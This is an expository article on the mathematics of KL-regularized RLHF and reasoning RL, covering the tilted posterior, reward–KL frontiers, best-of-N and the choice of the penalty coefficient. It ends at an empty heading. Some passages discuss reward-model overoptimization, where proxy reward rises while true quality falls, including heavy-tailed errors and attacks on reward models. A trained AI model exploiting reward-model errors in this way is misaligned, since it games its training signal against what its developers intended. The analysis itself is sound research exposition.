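# How practical RLHF and reasoning RL depart from the ideal tilted posterior

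## The target distribution of KL-regularized training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over every response it could write, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, written π.

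Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually train it on example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the resulting model. The model samples responses to a prompt, a reward function r assigns each response y a score r(y), and a parameter update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's choices between responses. In reasoning RL, it comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

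Reward alone is a poor objective because the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it arbitrarily among the top scorers if several tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, and that a model that can write only one response is undesirable even if that response is the best. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π0, which is normally the model at the start of RL.

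### The objective and its optimum

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ), summed over all responses y.

KL(π‖π0) is the average log ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π0, taken over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. KL(π0‖π) swaps the two policies, so it averages over responses drawn from π0 and generally has a different value. In what follows, KL(π‖π0) is the reverse KL and KL(π0‖π) is the forward KL, but usage varies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward" for KL(π‖π0), so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

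For each prompt, KL-regularized training sets out to maximize

objective(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E_π[r] is the expected reward of a response drawn from π. The KL coefficient β, a positive number, works as an exchange rate: at β = 0.5, each nat of drift costs half a unit of reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained a version of GPT-2 this way, had several purposes for the penalty. It favours variety in the output. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are trustworthy. In their story-continuation tasks it even carried part of the task, because the human judges rated style and the experimenters relied on the penalty for coherence and topic.

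Among all possible distributions over responses, exactly one maximizes this objective:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

This is the tilted posterior, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Dividing by the partition function Z, the average of exp(r/β) under π0, makes the probabilities sum to one. Z must be finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper limit.

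The odds between two responses under π* equal their odds under π0 multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds. A response with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes Z but not π*. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those π0 can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, contrasts this limit with practical RLHF, where the policy must stay close enough to π0 that the reward remains a reliable guide.

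The reason π* is the optimum takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π0(y) + β·log Z. Put that into the objective. The terms in π0 cancel against those inside the penalty, and what remains is

objective(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The maximum is therefore β·log Z, attained only by π*, and any other policy falls short by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). Nearly everything in the later sections relies on this identity. Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that finding the maximum from it needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative.

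Two KL divergences are easy to confuse. KL(π‖π0) measures drift from the starting model, which the training objective penalizes. KL(π‖π*) measures distance from the ideal result, and it falls whenever the objective rises. A policy's drift from π0 alone does not determine how far it is from π*.

The identity also makes it possible to compare policies without knowing Z. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares RL methods by their reward minus KL penalty because this number is a rescaled and shifted distance to π*. If two policies share the same π0, r and β, dividing the difference between their objectives by β gives how much closer one is to π* than the other. The absolute distance is harder to compute because it depends on Z, an average over all responses, including rare ones with high rewards.

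This mathematics predates its use in language models. Dymetman traces the exponential form to work on control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) and to Ziebart's work on maximum-entropy RL (2010). Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the formula for language models without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) and showed that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*).

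### A running example

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses. W is wrong and earns reward 0, while A and B are correct and each earn reward 1. The reference policy gives W probability 0.6, A 0.3 and B 0.1, so before RL the model is correct 40% of the time and produces A three times as often as B.

With β = 0.5, the tilt factor is exp(0) = 1 for W and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for each of the correct responses, A and B. Z is 0.6 + 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 3.56, and dividing by Z gives posterior probabilities of about 0.169 for W, 0.623 for A and 0.208 for B. Expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.831, and KL(π*‖π0) is 0.394 nats. The objective is 0.831 − 0.5 × 0.394 ≈ 0.634, which equals β·log Z, as expected.

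Four other policies show how the identity behaves. All figures are for β = 0.5.

| Policy | W | A | B | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) | Objective | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| Part of the way | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.081 | 0.559 | 0.150 |
| Posterior π* | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.831 | 0.394 | 0.634 | 0 |
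| Correct only, 3:1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.185 |
| Always A | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.204 | 0.398 | 0.473 |

In every row, 0.634 minus the objective equals half the last column, up to rounding. The policy in the bottom row always answers A and is always right, yet its objective is slightly lower than the reference policy's. At this β, the KL penalty for giving up B entirely outweighs the gain from perfect accuracy.

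The posterior keeps A and B at 3:1 for every value of β because their rewards are equal. If a trained model produces A and B at 10:1, no value of β can explain it, so the cause must lie in the training procedure. As β varies, π* traces the curve of best achievable trade-offs between reward and drift.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Here π0 is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) plays the role of the likelihood, Z is the normalizing constant and π* is the posterior. In the running example, the prior odds of a correct response are 2:3 and the likelihood favours correct responses by a factor of 7.39, so the posterior odds are about 4.9:1.

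Work on control as inference had already read control problems in a similar way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley set out this reading for RLHF and called it an underappreciated perspective. In their derivation, the "evidence" is fairly literally an event, "this response is optimal", which either holds or doesn't. Its probability is exp(r(y)), with rewards at or below zero so that the probability never exceeds one. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, conditioning the model on the event gives the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

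The same procedure works for the running example. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards leaves π* unchanged. A and B then always pass the test, and W passes with probability exp(−2), about 0.135. If we draw many responses from π0 and discard those that fail, about 48% remain. Of these, 16.9% are W, 62.3% are A and 20.8% are B, so filtering the reference model's output gives the posterior without any training.

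RL approximates the same distribution by adjusting the model's weights. This is variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior that cannot be computed directly. The family here is whatever the network can represent, and π* may lie outside it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 paper for the equivalence but uses sampling instead. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and steers a population of partial trajectories toward π* with a separately trained value function. With enough computation at test time, it outperformed GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on shopping, science and crafting benchmarks.

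Reading the target as a posterior is useful mainly because it separates the choice of target from the job of reaching it. A model can behave badly because the reward defines the wrong posterior or because training failed to approximate a good one, and the remedies differ. The reading also offers a way to reason about what a trained model is. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat RL with a KL penalty as one way to extract a conditional distribution from a pretrained model. If that is right, much of what researchers know about the pretrained model carries over to the trained one. However, they were unsure whether viewing models as predictors is the best framework for RLHF.

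The Bayesian reading has limits. Its likelihood is stipulated, since nobody observes an event with probability exp(r/β) and developers choose β. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe β as a hyperparameter without a clear meaning, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, speaks more cautiously of a generalized Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their account gives little help in choosing hyperparameters. It also does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from π0 during RLHF. The identity holds despite these limits on its interpretation, but it describes only the objective. Whether a real training run ends at π* is an empirical question.

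### Three kinds of departure

Fan notes that PPO-style training, GRPO and similar methods optimize surrogates for the objective, and claims only that the posterior is their target in principle. Real runs can depart from the posterior in three ways, and all three can occur in the same run.

**Not reaching the target.** In this case, training moves the policy toward π* but stops early or stalls. The "part of the way" row in the table shows such a policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in a task with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimal policy's reward by sampling from π0 and reweighting. After two million training episodes of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, they found a "significant gap from optimality", which longer training largely closed. They also reported that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at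 quite different values of KL(π‖π0). Since each β has a single optimum, these runs cannot all have reached it.

If an update rule differs from the true gradient of the objective, a run can converge perfectly and still end somewhere other than π*. This can happen because the KL penalty contains the policy's own probabilities. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues split the exact gradient of a reward that depends on the policy into two parts, one from the change in which responses the policy samples and the other from the change in the reward itself. For the penalty β·log(π/π0), the second part averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, so an algorithm can safely omit it. For other rewards that depend on π, it does not vanish. Small changes in how a program estimates KL from samples and uses it in the update can therefore change the distribution the policy converges to. When that happens,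 more training only brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

**Moving or removing the target.** The posterior depends on π0 and β, so changing either one during a run changes the target. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO set-up measured KL from a fixed checkpoint, while iterative variants can use the current policy as the reference. With β = 0 there is no posterior to approach. In the running example, every policy that avoids W then scores a perfect 1, including "correct only, 3:1", "always A" and a policy that always answers B, so the objective doesn't favor any of them. Which one a run ends at depends on the starting point and the sampling noise. *Target Policy Optimization* also found that GRPO could fail without the penalty. In small models trained from scratch, with reward only at the end of an episode, error rose over training. Those models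 had no pretrained distribution to preserve, so the result is evidence that the penalty helps keep updates stable, but it is little evidence about drift in large language models.

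## Reward–KL frontiers and the best achievable trade-off

The distance to π* is hard to compute, so researchers usually judge RL algorithms by plotting expected reward against drift from the reference policy, KL(π‖π0). Each policy is one point, and a series of policies forms what *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) calls a reward–KL tradeoff curve. An algorithm with a higher curve gets more reward for the same drift. The highest achievable curve is the reward–KL frontier, and it consists entirely of tilted posteriors.

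### Plotting a policy

To place a policy on the plot, an experimenter samples responses from it on a set of test prompts. The vertical coordinate is the average reward of these responses, and the horizontal coordinate is their average log(π(y)/π0(y)). A curve can come from a single training run, with one point per saved checkpoint, or from several runs with different values of β, with one point for each run's final policy.

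The checkpoints of a training run may not trace a smooth reward–KL curve. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares standard RLHF with ABC, a method that spreads the reward model's score over individual tokens. With ABC, reward and KL both rose fairly steadily, and reward was higher than with standard RLHF at almost every KL value. The curve for standard RLHF was hook-shaped because KL grew too large and then shrank as the run converged. Developers who stop a run when it reaches a target KL may therefore stop it too early.

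Algorithms must be compared at equal KL because almost any of them can get more reward by allowing a larger KL, through a smaller β or a longer run. In the earlier table, for example, "always A" gets more reward than the posterior, but its KL is about three times as large.

### The upper limit

Write t = 1/β, and let Λ(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(t·r) under π0, which is log Z. The derivative Λ′(t) is the average reward when each response has weight exp(t·r), and that is the expected reward of π*. The log ratio of π* to π0 for any response is t·r − Λ(t), and averaging it under π* gives the KL. So for each β,

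reward of π* = Λ′(t), and KL(π*‖π0) = t·Λ′(t) − Λ(t).

Raising t from zero traces a curve that starts at π0 and moves up and to the right. No policy lies above it, and the proof uses the earlier identity, by which any policy π falls short of the maximum objective by β·KL(π‖π*). Writing out the two objectives and dividing by β gives

KL(π‖π*) = [ KL(π‖π0) − KL(π*‖π0) ] + ( E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ) / β.

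The left side cannot be negative. If the KL of π is no larger than that of π*, the first bracket is zero or less, so π cannot have the higher reward. For training under a fixed KL limit, Yang and colleagues proved the matching result that the unique best policy is the tilted posterior whose β makes the KL equal to the limit.

The same equation relates gaps on the plot to KL divergence from a posterior. If π has the same reward as some π*, the horizontal gap between them equals KL(π‖π*). If the two have the same KL from π0, the vertical gap equals β KL(π‖π*). For example, a policy might answer W as often as the β = 0.5 posterior does but produce A and B at 10:1 instead of 3:1. Both have a reward of 0.831, but the policy's KL from π0 is 0.463 nats and the posterior's is 0.394, so KL(π‖π*) is 0.069 nats.

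Increasing t by a small amount dt raises the reward by Λ″(t) dt and the KL by tΛ″(t) dt, so the slope of the frontier is 1/t, which is β. The frontier is therefore very steep near π0 and flattens as the KL grows. In the running example, Λ(t) = log(0.6 + 0.4·exp(t)). At β = 1, the reward is 0.644 at a KL of 0.121 nats, and at β = 0.25, it is 0.973 at 0.782 nats. Beyond 0.916 nats, the frontier is flat at 1, the maximum reward.

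The plot cannot show whether a run reached the posterior its developer intended. The "part of the way" policy in the earlier table keeps the odds of A to B at 3:1, so it lies on the frontier. But it is the posterior for β ≈ 1.23, and the developer set β = 0.5. A run that stops early can therefore still lie on the frontier. A run falls below the frontier if it distorts the odds among equally good responses.

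### The square-root pattern

Suppose that the rewards of responses drawn from π0 follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then Λ(t) = μt + σ²t²/2. The reward of π* is μ + σ²t and its KL is σ²t²/2, and eliminating t gives

gain in reward = σ · √(2·KL).

When rewards are Gaussian, doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence. With σ = 1, gains of 1, 2 and 4 require 0.5, 2 and 8 nats. If Λ(t) is finite around zero, it is close to μt + σ²t²/2 for small t, so the frontier is approximately quadratic for small gains even when the rewards are not Gaussian.

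Experiments showed that reward rises roughly linearly with √KL before theorists explained why. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found this relation using reward-model scores, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel when the runs shared a reward model. They argued that when a policy changes slightly, its KL from the original grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward RL can achieve.

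Their argument explains why a line appears, but it applies to any smooth path away from π0, including paths in a poor direction, which give a shallower line. A straight line on a √KL plot is therefore not evidence that a policy is near the frontier. To be near the frontier, the slope must be close to σ√2, with σ measured on the reference policy's responses.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if the rewards under π0 are sub-Gaussian, every policy's gain is at most √(2σ²·KL), whatever algorithm produced it. Sub-Gaussian means roughly that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance σ². If extreme rewards are somewhat more common, the bound gains an extra term proportional to KL.

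The σ in this bound sometimes has to be larger than the standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.490, and at 0.117 nats the Gaussian formula gives a gain of 0.237, slightly below the true frontier gain of 0.240. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always valid, and here it gives a bound of 0.242.

If rewards are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially, Z is infinite for every β and neither π* nor a frontier exists. For example, suppose a reward above M has probability exp(−√M) under π0. A policy that puts one ten-thousandth of its probability on responses with rewards above a million gains about 100 in expected reward, with a KL from π0 of only about 0.1 nats. A higher threshold allows a larger gain with less KL.

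*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) applies this to reward models with errors. Limiting the KL guarantees good outcomes if the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, but it may not if they are heavy-tailed. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works so well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes making rare responses much more likely more heavily than KL does. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, this reduced the inflation of proxy reward (the reward used in training) and kept it closer to gold reward (the more trusted one used for judging) than a KL penalty did.

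Real language models have a finite vocabulary and a length limit, so Z is finite and the strict breakdown cannot happen. But a few rare, heavily overrated responses can still raise the frontier far above what one would estimate from ordinary samples. Binary correctness rewards avoid this problem because they cannot exceed 1.

### An exact formula and an estimator

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the bound with an equality. For every prompt, whatever the reward distribution,

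gain in reward = β × [ KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) ].

The proof again starts from the log ratio of π* to π0, which is r/β − log Z. Averaging it under π* gives E_π*[r] = β·KL(π*‖π0) + β·log Z, and averaging it under π0 gives E_π0[r] = −β·KL(π0‖π*) + β·log Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the formula. The sum of the reverse and forward KL is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the running example at β = 0.5, it is 0.394 + 0.469 = 0.863 nats, and multiplying by β gives the gain of 0.431.

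They present this as disproving the square-root scaling, which is too strong. For Gaussian rewards the forward KL is also σ²t²/2, so the two KLs sum to σ²t², and multiplying by β = 1/t gives σ²t, the same gain as before. The square-root law is therefore exact for Gaussian rewards. It is also a good approximation near π0 for most other rewards and, with a suitable σ, an upper bound for all sub-Gaussian ones. The new formula shows how the frontier departs from the square root when rewards are not Gaussian.

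The formula is awkward to use directly because it needs π*, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrote the gain as a covariance under π0, between the reward and the tilt factor exp(r/β)/Z. This gives an estimator that uses only the base model and the reward:

1. Sample n responses to the prompt from π0 and score each one.
2. Give each response the weight exp(r/β).
3. The weighted average reward estimates the reward of π*, and subtracting the plain average gives the gain.
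4. The weighted average divided by β, minus the log of the average weight, estimates KL(π*‖π0).

The procedure requires no training and no response probabilities. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the same samples for many values of β gives the whole frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt and values of β from 0.01 to 10 on a summarization task and a safety task. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough to estimate most of the curve.

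Small β is harder because the weights concentrate on a few very high rewards that the sample may not contain. For Gaussian rewards, the responses that dominate π* lie about σ/β standard deviations above the average, while the best of n samples lies only about √(2·log n) standard deviations above it. To include such responses, n must be at least about exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is the exponential of the KL. A frontier point at 9 nats needs about 8,000 samples per prompt, and one at 20 nats needs almost half a billion.

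For the same reason, the KL estimate can never exceed log n, which is 2.3 nats for 10 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. With 10 or 100 samples, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimated frontier was too low and ended at too small a KL. Their safety frontier ends at 9.14 nats, just below the limit for 10,000 samples, so that endpoint probably depends more on the sample size than on the model. Bai and colleagues reported KL values typically below 100 nats in their RLHF runs, and this method cannot estimate the frontier at several tens of nats.

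### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest reward. It changes no weights, but it defines a policy that can be placed on the reward–KL plot. Increasing N raises both the policy's expected reward and its KL from π0.

Many papers used log N − (N−1)/N as the KL of this policy. The formula comes from ranking each response by the fraction of π0's output that it beats on reward. If no two responses tie and each has low probability, the rank of a response drawn from π0 is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N such ranks, u, has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density is log N − (N−1)/N.

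Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL. It is accurate when N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, and loose when N is large compared with one over the probability of the best response, because further draws then mostly repeat what the policy already returns. In their simplest case, a model produces two outputs with equal probability and only one earns a reward. The true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For real prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20. The paper proposes a better estimate, based on the probability that π0 gives to the selected response. Mroueh extended the bound to rewards with ties, under a technical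 condition.

The table compares the running example with a case in which rewards under π0 are Gaussian and no responses repeat. In the running example, ties for the best response are broken at random.

| N | Running example: share correct | Running example: true KL | log N − (N−1)/N | Gaussian: best-of-N gain | Gaussian: frontier gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.117 | 0.193 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ |
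| 4 | 0.870 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 0.9997 | 0.914 | 1.835 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 3.615 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |

In the running example, best-of-N lies on the frontier for every N. The reward takes only two values, so selection moves probability from W to the correct responses and keeps the ratio of A to B at 3:1. Any policy that does this is a tilted posterior, and best-of-2 is the one with β ≈ 1.02. Using the formula in place of the true KL would put best-of-2 at 0.193 nats and make it look inefficient. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves relying on the formula could make best-of-N look worse than it was, but not better.

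With Gaussian rewards, best-of-N falls 7 to 9% short of the frontier for the values of N in the table, because it weights responses by their rank while π* weights them by the exponential of their reward. The gap closes slowly as N grows. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N with N = exp(KL) and π* become equivalent for long responses, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens.

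Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-N close to the estimated frontier at every N up to 10,000. Its largest gain on the safety task was 2.722, against 2.764 for the frontier, and on summarization it was 0.385 against 0.387. Part of this agreement is automatic, because when β is very small, their estimator puts nearly all the weight on the best of the 10,000 sampled responses, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at moderate KL is better evidence that best-of-N is close to the frontier. Best-of-N has to generate N responses for every answer, which is why developers want RL to reach the same curve.

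### From ranking algorithms to measuring a shortfall

Earlier comparisons did not plot the best achievable reward at each KL. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt therefore changes neither P3O's updates nor π*. It can change PPO's updates, because PPO has to learn the level of the reward with a separate value model.

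They compared P3O with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They adapted DPO to learn from fresh samples scored by a reward model. They tested models of 1 and 6 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions, measuring average reward and KL on 200 to 280 test prompts every 500 gradient steps. On summarization, DPO needed 25% more KL than P3O for the same reward. On question answering, P3O had a better reward–KL curve than both PPO and DPO, with rewards 0.1 to 0.3 higher.

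These results are now mainly of historical interest. They rank three implementations from 2023, but a ranking cannot show how close the winner was to the best possible result, or whether a poor result came from a weak algorithm or bad tuning. The comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues is now the more informative test because it measures each policy against a computed frontier. PPO and GRPO both fell well below that frontier. The comparison excluded DPO because DPO does not use an explicit reward model.

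### Traps in reading the plots

**Proxy or gold reward.** The vertical axis usually shows the proxy reward, and a policy can lie exactly on the proxy frontier while its gold reward falls. Suppose that in the running example B is actually worthless but the reward model gives it a score of 2, while W and A still score 0 and 1. The gold reward is then the probability of A, which is 0.3 under π0. As β falls, the probability of A under the exact posterior for the proxy rises to 0.38 at β ≈ 1.1, then drops to 0.27 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 0.25. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.5 to nearly 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found a similar rise and fall in the gold reward of trained policies.

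Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the loss. It depends on exp(error/β), so a smaller β magnifies the same reward-model error exponentially. Averaging several reward models reduces the loss if their errors cancel on average, but errors the models share do not cancel. Bai and colleagues checked for the problem by training one reward model on each half of their preference data and optimizing against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores.

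The result also depends on the judge. In the 2023 comparison, DPO won 49.5% of its matches against P3O when judged by the proxy reward but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to DPO's greater drift.

**Per-token or per-sequence KL.** The frontier formulas need the KL of whole responses, which is the sum of the KL at each token. A KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 8 nats over 400 tokens. Papers that report the average per token cannot be compared with those that report the total. The per-token average also falls when a policy pads its answers with text that π0 would have written anyway, although the total stays the same.

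**Averaging over prompts.** The exact results hold for each prompt separately, but plots show averages over prompts. The best average reward for a given average KL comes from using one β for all prompts, which allows more KL where rewards vary more. Suppose two prompts have Gaussian rewards, one with σ = 1 and one with σ = 3, and the average KL is limited to 2 nats. A single β gives 0.4 nats to the first prompt and 3.6 to the second, for an average gain of 4.47. Giving 2 nats to each yields an average gain of only 4.0. Best-of-N with a fixed N has about the same KL on every prompt when responses rarely repeat, so it can fall further below the best trade-off on a mixed set of prompts than on any single one. Curves from different prompt sets are not comparable, since easy prompts, on which every response earns the same reward, pull both the average gain and the average KL toward zero.

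**Noisy KL estimates.** The log ratio for one response can be far from the KL, and even negative. Under the posterior at β = 0.5 in the running example, it is 0.73 for a correct response and −1.27 for W, while the KL, which is the average log ratio, is 0.394. With one response to each of 200 such prompts, the standard error of the KL estimate is about 0.05 nats, or 13% of the KL. Noise of this size can shift a point along the KL axis past another method's curve. Noise also led Monteiro Paes and colleagues to leave the two PPO runs with the highest estimated gains out of their main plot for the summarization task.

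## How the penalty coefficient and reward scaling set the strength of the target

Each value of β gives one tilted posterior on the frontier, and a smaller β gives one further from π0. β enters the formula for π* only through the ratio r/β, so its value means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and multiplying both by ten leaves π* unchanged. In the running example at β = 0.5, the posterior answers W 16.9% of the time. If a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1, that rate would fall to about three in a billion.

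A better measure of strength is exp(d/β), the factor by which π* multiplies the odds between two responses whose rewards differ by d.

### What one unit of reward means

In RLHF, the reward model's training sets the unit of reward. Developers fit the model to people's choices between pairs of responses, using a loss function that treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A difference of one unit means predicted odds of e to 1, or a 73% chance, that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. The posterior odds between two responses are therefore the reference odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Setting β = 1 applies the preference odds once, much as Bayes' rule would for a single piece of evidence, while β = 0.02 amounts to counting the same evidence fifty times.

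Developers often shift the scores as well, which doesn't alter π*. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged zero. They did the same with human demonstrations in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) and in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The 2021 paper says the shift makes rewards slightly easier to compare across runs and probably helps optimization, "if at all".

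In reasoning RL, the developer chooses the reward scale, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.05, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by about 5 × 10^8 if the reward for a correct answer is 1, and by about 7 × 10^86 if it is 10.

### Coefficients in published work

The table gives the odds multiplier for a one-unit reward gap at the stated β. Most rows are RLHF runs. The last two use the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a 0/1 reward. For RLHF, the last column gives the predicted preference rate at which the posterior multiplies the odds of one response over another by ten.

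| Work | Reward | β | Odds multiplier per unit | Preference rate for tenfold odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Log odds | 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 52.9% |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Log odds | 0.02 in most runs | 5.2 × 10^21 | 51.2% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Log odds | Best near 0.01–0.02 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 5.2 × 10^21 | 50.6% to 51.2% |
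| Bai and colleagues | Log odds | 0.001 | 2.0 × 10^434 | 50.06% |
| Shah and colleagues | 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | – |
| Shah and colleagues | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2.7 | – |

The RLHF targets are very sharp relative to the accuracy of the rewards. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A model this accurate can't reliably distinguish a 51.2% preference from an even one, yet at β = 0.02 that difference changes the target's odds between the two responses tenfold.

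Developers chose these coefficients by judgment and experiment, not from a view about how sharp the posterior should be. For the book-summarizing models, they chose β in an "ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL that seemed reasonable. For InstructGPT, they compared values and found that β = 0 and β = 2 both gave poor results. The summarization researchers trained policies over a range of β against an early reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries after light optimization, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

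With a 0/1 reward, a huge multiplier is less alarming. Once wrong answers have almost no probability left, lowering β further barely changes the posterior, because the correct answers keep their relative odds. β determines how rare correct answers can be under the reference model before the posterior stops favoring them. Correct answers get half of the posterior's probability when their reference odds are exp(−1/β), which corresponds to a reference probability of about 27% at β = 1, 3.4% at β = 0.3, 0.0045% at β = 0.1 and two in a billion at β = 0.05. On a prompt that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, the posterior is correct 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05 but only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1.

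### Whether the smallest penalty did anything

Bai and colleagues wrote that their KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, probably had a very minor effect during most of training, since the KL was typically below 100 nats, and that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". At 100 nats the penalty subtracts only 0.1 from the reward. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, labelers would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time.

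The Gaussian formula from the previous section supports them. With Gaussian rewards, the posterior for β lies at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so a policy on the frontier at a given KL is the posterior for β = σ/√(2·KL). At 100 nats and σ = 1, that is β ≈ 0.07, about seventy times the 0.001 they set. For 0.001 to be the right value at 100 nats, σ would have to be about 0.014, and the reward model would predict that labelers were almost indifferent between any two responses. Their runs almost certainly ended far short of the posterior for β = 0.001, so something other than the penalty, such as the length of training or the limits on each update, determined where they ended.

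The same calculation is less decisive for the 2020 summarization models, which finished at a KL of 14 to 19 nats with β = 0.05. If σ, the spread of rewards under π0, was about 0.3, they were near their target. If σ was 1, they were well short of it, at the posterior for a β of 0.16 to 0.19. Without σ, β and the final KL aren't enough to tell how close they came.

### Fixing the distance instead of the price

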